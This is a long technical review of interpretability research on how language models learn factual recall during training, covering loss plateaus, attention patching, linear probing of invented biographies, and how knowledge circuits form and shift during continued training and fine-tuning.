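Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned which values were possible for each attribute, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, while the model recalled almost nothing correctly. Finally, the loss dropped below the baseline as the model learned which values belonged to which people. At about the same time, the model also began to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in its training data.

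The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the model needed roughly the same number of biographies per person to leave the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The weights may have reached a region where the loss is almost flat in every direction, which slows progress. Or the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the values belong to that person. They think the near-proportional growth supports the second explanation.

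The three phases appeared in all five runs of the main experiment and persisted when the researchers changed the learning rate, batch size or model size. They also appeared in a recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention, so a plateau alone is not evidence that attention heads are forming.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, derived a similar sequence mathematically for a much simpler model. Each of their training sequences contains one subject token, one relation token and random filler, and the model has to predict the answer. The model is a single attention head without the usual step that makes attention weights add up to 1. Every token's embedding is at right angles to all the others, so the score of an answer $a$ is

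$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \sum_t K(z_t)\,V(a, z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, $K(z)$ is how much attention the head gives to token $z$, and $V(a,z)$ is how strongly that token supports the answer $a$. For the capital of Canada, the token "Canada", the token "capital" or both can raise the score of "Ottawa".

All the weights start close to zero. Because $K$ and $V$ multiply each other, each grows faster when the other is larger, so the weights for a token with a slightly stronger training signal soon become much larger than the rest. Relation tokens have the stronger signal because there are fewer of them. The same imbalance exists in the biographies, where 64,000 people share 200 universities. Each university has 320 graduates on average, so it appears in sentences about education 320 times as often as it appears with any one graduate's name.

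Nichani and colleagues prove that if subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model goes through a stage in which its predictions come as close as desired to

$$p(a \mid r) = \text{the share of subjects whose answer to relation } r \text{ is } a$$

At this stage, the weights for all subjects are still close to zero. If asked for the capital of France, the model would pick a capital at random. Its answer depends on the relation but not on the subject, much like the output of the relation heads in Pythia-2.8B, which promote capitals in general. With more training, the loss goes to zero and the model gets every answer right.

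In a test with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the loss started at the value for random guessing among all answers, paused at log 8 (2.1 nats), the value for guessing among one relation's eight answers, and then fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this setup, so the stage can occur outside the range the proof covers. An attention head with the usual normalization and random embeddings went through a similar stage.

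This theory explains why general answers come first, but it doesn't predict where the model will store the individual facts. The simplified model has no feed-forward block, so its facts have to be in the attention weights. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model with a feed-forward block can store facts in either the attention or the feed-forward weights. In their experiments, having more attention parameters compensated for having fewer feed-forward parameters.

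The simplified model also can't show whether attention comes first. Each subject has its own attention weight, so learning to attend to "Canada" doesn't help the model attend to "France". For any one subject, $K$ and $V$ also grow together. In a real language model, a head that has learned to attend to names can attend to any name, including the names of people the model hasn't learned any facts about.

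### Training with attention from another checkpoint

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was stuck on the plateau because its attention did not yet connect a person's name to the place where the value appears. Attention matters for learning because errors travel back through the same connections that carry information forward. If a head's attention weights are fixed, the error signal that reaches the vector $x_j$ at position $j$ through this head is

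$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_j W^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $o$ is the head's output, $W$ is its matrix and $\alpha_j$ is the weight it gives to position $j$. If the share of the head's attention on the last token of a name rises from 2% to 50%, the correction reaching the name through this head becomes 25 times as strong, other things being equal. The feed-forward blocks that process the name then get a much clearer signal about what to store.

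To test this idea, the researchers trained a reference model and saved checkpoints from before, during and after the plateau. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights. At every step, the new model and one frozen reference checkpoint processed the same biographies. In each layer, the new model used the checkpoint's attention pattern (the attention weights $\alpha_j$) instead of computing its own. It took nothing else from the checkpoint, so it still had to learn its own embeddings, feed-forward blocks and the matrices that determine what information attention carries between tokens.

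Attention patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the new model's plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the first phase of learning. While the model is learning which universities exist, it needs only the words that show the sentence is about a university, so it attends more to those words and less to the name. An untrained network spreads its attention more evenly, so more of the error signal can reach the name.

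They also tracked attention directly in the reference model. Within a few hundred steps, the last token of a name was attending strongly to the name's other tokens in the first layer, which the model needs in order to combine them. This may have happened so early because a person's name also helps predict which template comes next, since the model sees only 20 of the 25 templates for each person. Extraction requires attention from the position just before the value back to the name. This attention was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau.

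The parts of the recall circuit that depend on attention formed at different times. The model began combining the tokens of names almost immediately, while the attention needed for extraction developed during the plateau, before the model could recall most individual facts.

### How far this supports an order

The patching experiment is stronger evidence than the attention measurements, which Zucchet and colleagues describe as purely correlational. A head can attend strongly to a name and still contribute little if the vector it carries from there is close to zero. But because the patching replaced every head's pattern in every layer at once, it shows only that attention patterns as a whole can remove the plateau, not which heads or layers are responsible.

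The feed-forward blocks may hold weak traces of facts during the plateau. The loss would still stay near the baseline if attention couldn't yet extract them. Probing the vector at the name during the plateau could detect such traces.

The late reference checkpoints already knew the people in the biographies, so their attention patterns might also differ slightly from person to person and give the new model information about individuals. Other results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. In a separate experiment with 128,000 people, a model trained first on a subset of them and then on everyone reached 94.9% accuracy. A model trained only on a fixed group of 83,000 people reached 97.7% on that group, which would be 63.3% of the full population. The first model therefore learned something from the subset that helped it learn about the rest.

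The order in these experiments seems to contradict the one in Pythia-1.4B, where the lower feed-forward blocks began to support the right answer long before the upper attention layers did, but the measurements differ. The Pythia study measured how much attention's output added to the right answer's score, which depends on the information a head copies as well as where it attends. If a head attends to "Canada" before the feed-forward blocks have stored anything about Canada, it will add nothing to the score of "Ottawa".

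Both results would hold if attention first learned which tokens to attend to, the feed-forward blocks then learned to supply the subject's attributes, and attention's contribution to the answer rose only after that. A study could test this by measuring all three in one training run.

### Old memories with new attention

If attention learns a skill that works for any name, that skill should remain useful when the facts change. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) tests the equivalent idea on random sequences of 100 bits. The paper's smaller models, which have one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, must predict each bit from the ones before it. Because the bits are random, a model can do well only by memorizing them.

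The training set contained 100,000 sequences, some much more common than others. After 40,000 steps, the experimenters replaced all of them with new random sequences. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

By the end of training, the models had forgotten the original set. The experimenters then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. Much of what the models had memorized about them must therefore have been in the old feed-forward weights, in a form the new attention weights could still use. Beating chance is a weak test, though. Combining the old attention weights with the new feed-forward weights would help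 show whether attention had also stored some of the sequences.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what information the attention layer passes on. Every 1,000 steps, they gave a model 1,000 sequences it had never seen and trained a linear classifier to identify each one from the attention layer's output. The classifier was more than 80% accurate early in the model's training and continued to improve. A classifier that used the feed-forward output never reached 50% accuracy and later got worse, which fits with the feed-forward network turning a sequence's identity into a prediction of its next bit.

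In another test, the researchers copied the model every 50 steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its feed-forward weights on new sequences. Copies from later in training learned the new sequences better, most clearly in the larger models. The frozen attention can't have adapted to those sequences, so this result supports the idea that attention learns a reusable skill. However, each copy also inherited the feed-forward weights from that step, which may have become a better starting point for learning and so account for part of the improvement.

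When the experimenters set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn. This shows that the feed-forward network needs information about earlier bits, but not that trained attention is better than untrained attention. To test that, they could have given every copy the same feed-forward weights and varied only how long its attention had been trained.

The division of labour resembles the one in the biographies, in that attention is reusable and the feed-forward weights store particular memories. But most of these heads read from fixed positions in a sequence, whereas an extraction head has to find a name that can occur anywhere in a sentence. The test also compares the attention layer with the whole feed-forward network, so it can't show whether a memory moves between neurons within that network.

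### When a name is enough to recall a fact

The training text affects whether a model stores a fact where it can later retrieve it to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the six attributes always in the same order. The models learned to predict the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers then trained them to answer questions about half of the people, but the models averaged only 9.7% accuracy on questions about the other half.

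They looked for the missing knowledge with linear probes at six positions in each biography, each just before one attribute. The probes read the last layer's vectors, so they locate information by token position, not by layer. The table shows how well a probe predicted the first token of the employer's name before the text mentioned any attribute, and the average accuracy on questions about all six attributes.

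| Training text for each person | Employer predicted before any attribute | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% | 96.6% |

When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the attributes in a fixed order, the probe did no better than guessing until the token just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model could reproduce the employer, but it needed the preceding text. It may have learned that a person with a certain birth date and university works for a certain company, without learning to connect the company to the name. Shuffling removes this shortcut because any attribute can come first, and the model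 must then predict it from the name alone.

In another dataset, every biography gave the birth date before the birthplace, though the sentence order otherwise varied. The probe for the birthplace was much more accurate once the text had mentioned the birth date, so the fixed order led the model to attach the birthplace to the birth date. Depending on how the training text presents a fact, it can be available at the person's name or only at a later word.

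The models also failed to answer the questions when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. This fine-tuning should have allowed the models to use information present at the name in the middle layers, which a probe of the last layer could miss. The researchers also gave the model only a person's name and probed the vector at the token that followed. This probe's accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on the questions.

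How well the model recalled facts about one person also depended on the text about other people. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied and shuffled biographies, to the training set. Accuracy on the people with one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach attributes to names, then done the same for everyone else. This is further evidence that many facts share part of the recall circuit.

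Allen-Zhu and Li probed only finished models, so they didn't track where facts were stored during training. But their results suggest one way a fact could move. If a fact first appears in a single document, the model may be able to recall it only after similar text. As the fact appears in other wordings, it may become available at the subject's name. An experimenter could test this by training on one biography per person, adding varied ones later, and probing the name at each checkpoint.

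More variety doesn't help at every stage. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied this in a very small, four-layer model. The facts were 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens, placed in sequences that followed ten templates. They varied how many templates each pair appeared in during training, then tested recall in the others.

Models trained with only one or two templates per fact failed to recall facts in new templates if the position of the facts varied between templates. If the position was fixed, low variety only delayed recall slightly. Facts that appeared in nine of the ten templates took longer to learn, even in familiar contexts. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate variety gave the best recall in new templates, but by 16,000 steps the models with high variety had caught up. A researcher who compared only early checkpoints could wrongly conclude that varied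 text makes recall worse.

Behnia and colleagues also repeated the attention patching on text with little variety, using patterns from a model trained on varied text. The new model learned where in the sequence a fact belonged, but still couldn't recall the right fact in new templates. Recall improved when they also gave it the other model's output matrix, but the matrix alone didn't help. Good attention patterns removed the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, but the biographies there were already varied. Attention may determine how quickly a model learns when the text is varied enough for it to separate facts from their contexts, but may not be enough when the text isn't.

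### Would natural text produce the same plateau?

These experiments give clear results because their training data has features that natural text lacks. Every biography covers the same six attributes, and in the main experiment every person appears equally often. The sentences come from a small set of templates, so once the model knows them, recall is nearly the only thing left to learn. The networks are also much smaller than OLMo-7B. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that recall in natural text goes through a similar plateau.

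Uneven frequencies probably make such a plateau shorter. In one experiment, they sampled the $i$-th person with a probability proportional to

$$i^{-\alpha}$$

so that everyone is equally common when $\alpha$ is 0, and a few people are far more common than the rest when it is 1. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Frequent people gave the model enough repetition to develop its attention early. After the plateau, however, the model took longer to learn about rare people because it saw them less often.

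If pretraining works the same way, a model could learn to recall facts about the best-known people and countries early on, then use the same attention circuit for thousands of others. It would still learn rarer facts later because it would need to see enough mentions of them, but the circuit for recalling them would already exist.

The public training runs don't show whether there is a plateau. Pythia-1B's early preference for "the" after "Madrid is located in" reflected only grammar. In the stage that Nichani and colleagues describe, the model would instead spread its probability over many countries. OLMo-7B already ranked the correct official language among its top ten predictions at 20 billion tokens, which could reflect either weak recall of the fact or a general bias toward common languages.

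To tell these apart, a researcher could take facts of similar frequency from one relation and compare the model's loss on them with the loss from guessing based on the relation alone. In a plateau, the loss would stay at that level for several checkpoints. The checkpoints would have to be close together early in training, because a short plateau for the most common facts could begin and end between two of Pythia's checkpoints.

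## Circuits for new facts when training continues

A model trained from scratch has to learn how to recall facts at the same time as it learns the facts themselves. Researchers can separate the two by further training a finished model, which can already recall facts, on facts that can't have been in its original training data. They can then trace the circuit for the new facts after each pass over the text. This shows a circuit forming in much more detail than the public checkpoints do, but much of that circuit may exist before the experiment begins.

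### Fifty thousand new biographies

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued training four small models on biographies of 50,000 people. About 40,000 have invented names, and the rest have the names of real celebrities, which probably appeared in the models' pretraining data. Everyone, including the celebrities, has a randomly assigned birth date, city, major, university and employer.

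The text contains between one and 27 biographies of each person, about 10 million tokens in total. GPT-2 Small trained on it for 25 epochs, or about 250 million tokens, which is an eighth of the interval between Pythia's regular checkpoints.

Ou and colleagues treated each model as a graph. Its edges are the connections through which one component's output reaches another, such as a feed-forward block and a later attention head. They took prompts such as "[name] lives in the city of" and paired each with the name of another person. An attribution score then estimates how much an edge contributes to the model's preference for the right answer:

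$$S(e) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

$z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sending component's outputs for the right name and the other name, $z_v$ is the receiving component's activation, and $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two prompts. The loss $L$ falls as the right answer's score rises above that of the other person's answer. The sum averages the slope of the loss over $m = 5$ steps between the prompts. If swapping the names changes the sender's output by 2 and the average slope is 0.3, the edge scores 0.6.

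The edges with the highest absolute scores form the circuit, which has to reproduce more than 70% of the whole model's performance.

| Model | Parameters | Edges in the model | Edges in the circuit | Epochs | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 32,491 | 8,000 | 25 | epoch 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 231,877 | 20,000 | 15 | epoch 4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 742,996 | 50,000 | 10 | epoch 1 |
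| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 886,597 | 50,000 | 7 | epoch 1 |

Each model's circuits have the same number of edges throughout training, so the method can detect edges replacing one another but not a circuit growing.

### A fast phase and a slow one

Ou and colleagues found the turning points in the table by measuring how concentrated each circuit was. They calculated each edge's share of the circuit's total absolute score and took the entropy of these shares, as Kim and colleagues did for neuron activity. Lower entropy means greater concentration. For example, four edges with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, which drops to 0.94 if one edge has 70% and the others 10% each. In all four models, entropy fell quickly until the turning point and more slowly afterwards, so recall of the new facts became more concentrated. This is compatible with the growing number of heads that Hakimi and colleagues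 found in OLMo-7B, because a few components can gain importance while others join the circuit.

Ou and colleagues call the two periods formation and optimization. In their account, the important components join the circuit during formation, and the computations inside them improve during optimization. The circuit's overlap with the final circuit also rose quickly at first and then more slowly. This is weaker evidence for two phases than it seems, because any set that changes gradually becomes more like its final version over time. A process that slows smoothly can also look like two phases, especially in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, where the first phase lasts a single epoch.

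A test across checkpoints in GPT-2 Small supports the two phases better. Ou and colleagues took the edges of the circuits at the start of training, just before and just after the turning point, and at the end. They ran each set of edges with the weights of every checkpoint and measured how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions. All four sets improved during optimization but not during formation, and the two later sets finished 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. The choice of edges therefore mattered, but the weights continued to improve after the edges had largely settled. Even the edges from the start of training improved, which suggests that the model partly reused connections it already had.

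In the two larger models, the turning point came too early to depend much on individual facts. After one epoch, TinyLlama had trained on each of the rarest people only once. Whatever it had learned by then probably applied to all the biographies, such as the sentence templates or the set of possible cities.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, found a similar time course with invented names for 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog". In GPT-2 Large, the circuits' density (the share of possible connections they contain) rose sharply for about 1.5 epochs and levelled off after the fifth. A few central components also became more dominant. The circuits could grow because Yao and colleagues kept as many connections as were needed to preserve 70% of the model's performance. This rule may account for some of the growth, since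 a model that hasn't learned a concept has little performance to preserve.

### A circuit that doesn't seem to settle

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, used the same scoring method and concluded that circuits do not consolidate. They trained Llama 3.2 1B for ten epochs on recent versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages. Most edges of the original circuit dropped out within the first epoch, and the overlap with that circuit kept falling. Recall of the updated facts rose and fell from epoch to epoch. In a longer run on 100 pages, recall peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5 and then dropped to 20–23%.

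The two studies' findings conflict more on recall than on circuits. Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one, while Mousavi and colleagues compared each circuit with the first. A circuit that changed steadily from the first to the final one would produce both results. When Mousavi and colleagues ran the original edges with later weights, those edges performed best in the last epochs, so the model had not stopped using them.

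The training method may explain the poor recall. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. They applied it only to two kinds of attention matrix, so the feed-forward blocks, where much of subject enrichment happens, could not change. They also derived their circuits from a single question about a country's head of state, which they asked for at most 25 places.

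### Do the deeper layers change first?

Ou and colleagues conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow, with the middle and deeper layers first learning to extract attributes and the lower layers then enriching their representations of the subjects. They base the first half of this claim on changes in GPT-2 Small and Medium. During circuit formation, mover heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, rose from almost zero as a share of the circuit's components, while the share of relation heads fell. Both changes occurred mainly in the middle and deeper layers, and both shares levelled off at the turning point. The share of mixed heads remained stable.

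The circuits also came to include more edges that start in middle and deeper layers, and fewer that start in lower layers. But the total number of edges was fixed, so the lower layers may have lost edges only because other edges rose above theirs in the ranking.

Better enrichment could also explain the rise in mover heads, which Ou and colleagues attribute to extraction. A head is labeled a mover based on how much of its contribution comes from the subject tokens. If the lower layers add more attributes to the subject's vector, a head that already attends to the subject will copy more useful information from it, and can become a mover head without any change in its own weights.

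The second half of the claim is mostly an inference. Performance kept improving after the circuit's structure had settled, and at the end of the prompt, the right answer began to appear in earlier layers. But Ou and colleagues did not probe the subject's vector, so they could not tell whether enrichment improved later than extraction.

### Known names and new names

At every stage, the models recalled the invented facts about celebrities better than those about invented people. Ou and colleagues take this to mean that models learn new facts more efficiently when the facts relate to existing knowledge. The names may also be part of the reason. A model can probably already recognize a celebrity's name, but the invented people have random combinations of first, middle and last names from shared lists, so the model has to learn to tell them apart before it can attach an employer to each. An experimenter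 could separate the two explanations by first teaching the model to distinguish the invented names without giving it any facts that resemble the tested ones.

The models were also better at recalling facts about people who had more biographies. To find out whether common and rare facts use different circuits, Ou and colleagues took the circuits found with each group and tested them on the other. Circuits found with rare facts did about as well on common facts as circuits found with common facts did. Both kinds did poorly on rare facts. This suggests that common and rare facts share a route through the network, and that the model fails to recall rare facts because it has a weaker representation of the person.

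### Learning a fact without learning to retrieve it

A model can also have a good representation of a fact and still fail to produce it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by training Pythia-410M in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 invented countries and their capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and short entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, both copies saw the same text about 1,000 other invented countries, with every fact written as a statement.

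Both copies then completed statements about the new countries almost perfectly (99.5% and 99.7%). For list entries such as "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in training, the first copy never gave the right capital, while the second did so 97.7% of the time. The first copy still scored zero after four times as much training in the second stage. With the wording "X's capital is", however, the second copy gave the right capital only 16.5% of the time.

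Jang and colleagues then used activation patching on the copy trained only on statements. They gave it a list entry and replaced the vector at the last position, where the model predicts the answer, with a vector from another prompt. The table shows how often the model then produced the right capital. Each column gives the layer whose input they replaced. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0.

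| Source of the new vector | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about the same country | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Statement about another country | 94.8% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 89.5% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At layer 0, the replacement only changes the final colon to "is". Much of the failure therefore comes from how the prompt ends. But at layer 6, the vector from the weather sentence no longer helps, so by then the useful vector must contain more than the identity of the last word.

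The second row is the best evidence that the model had stored the fact in a usable form. A vector from a statement about another country doesn't contain the right capital, so the model must have obtained the capital from the rest of the list entry. This is consistent with the model extracting it from the subject's token. Patching at the country's token had no effect at any layer from 0 to 6, which also suggests that the problem lay elsewhere. That test is less clear because Jang and colleagues describe their replacement vectors as coming from the answer position, and putting such a vector at the country's token could have erased the country's name.

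Skill at retrieving facts transfers from one set of facts to another. A first stage with the wrong capitals raised later accuracy from 1% to 68%, and a first stage about currencies raised it to 94%. These figures are averages over the list form and one other form ending in a colon. Jang and colleagues also shifted the vector before the answer towards the vectors that other forms produce, during the second stage and without changing the text. After that stage, with no shift applied, the model completed "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after training without the shift and 10% after training with a random shift.

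A fact that the model first recalls at a late checkpoint may have been stored some time earlier, if the model had not yet learned to retrieve facts with that kind of prompt. Some of the format-specific encodings found in finished models could likewise be part of retrieval rather than storage. Ou and colleagues tested recall with only one template per relation, so part of what developed during their formation phase may have been the ability to answer that template.

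### Movement during fine-tuning

Circuits also move when a model learns other facts. After the main experiment, Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies, and more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed within ten epochs. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced forgetting.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this kind of movement in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of a task with the desired answers. They estimated the causal effect of each connection between weight matrices before and after an update, and added up the absolute changes:

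$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{after}} - I_{ij}^{\text{before}} \right|$$

They also measured repeatability by correlating the rankings of connections from two random samples of the same task. The table gives their results for two skills and two sets of facts in Mistral-7B, with distances in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, feed-forward | Repeatability, attention | Repeatability, feed-forward |
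|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For facts, the feed-forward blocks changed a little over a third as much as attention did. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge in feed-forward blocks stays in place while skills in attention migrate. They also describe the feed-forward changes for skills as negligible, but these were nearly twice as large as those for facts.

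Some of the difference between attention and feed-forward parts may come from measurement. Attention was less repeatable in all four tasks, so its noise floor is probably higher. The formula also sums the connections without dividing by their number, and the models have many more attention matrices than feed-forward ones. Even a corrected result would apply only to whole matrices, not to the neurons within them.

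An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the claim that circuits move. They fine-tuned a model on arithmetic but trained only 800 components, freezing the rest. When they chose components that were important before fine-tuning, the model did no better than with 800 random ones. It did better when they chose components from a circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the experiment used arithmetic, it doesn't show how far the components that matter for a fact would have moved.

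### Starting from random weights

Starting from a finished model may explain why the order of steps in Ou and colleagues' account differs from that in Pythia-1.4B, where the lower feed-forward blocks came first. A model that can already extract attributes needs only a small adjustment to do so in a new kind of sentence, and the same adjustment works for all 50,000 people. Storing the attributes takes longer because the model has to store each person's separately. Extraction could therefore settle first, even if it had developed second during pretraining. A network with random weights has no such ability to adjust, and models trained from scratch on biographies go through a long plateau while they develop the attention they need.

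The training text also differs, because Ou and colleagues repeated a small corpus of biographies only, while a pretraining corpus mixes facts with other text and presents common facts in many forms. Models can therefore learn during pretraining some of the retrieval that was missing in Pythia-410M. When Jang and colleagues trained other models only on statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B still produced 60% of the new capitals in list form, compared with about 4% for Pythia-1.4B and 5% for Llama 3.2 1B.

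Continued training probably resembles late pretraining more than early pretraining, because by then a model can recall common facts and is still learning rarer ones. Kim and colleagues added invented facts to OLMo-1B at four points in its pretraining, but they measured learning and forgetting rather than circuits. Repeating Ou and colleagues' experiment from several Pythia checkpoints, including the untrained network, would show whether the formation phase gets shorter as the model's existing mechanisms improve.

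Pretraining itself provides some evidence that circuits learned early help a model form memories later. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) studied a circuit for binding, which links an item to the information that belongs with it. The study moved 1.2 billion tokens, selected for their usefulness in forming this circuit, to the beginning of training without changing the text as a whole. The model still had an advantage on validation text after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens. In a separate experiment, early training of this kind helped a 350M model acquire memories later. The heads ranked highest for binding changed while the ability was forming.
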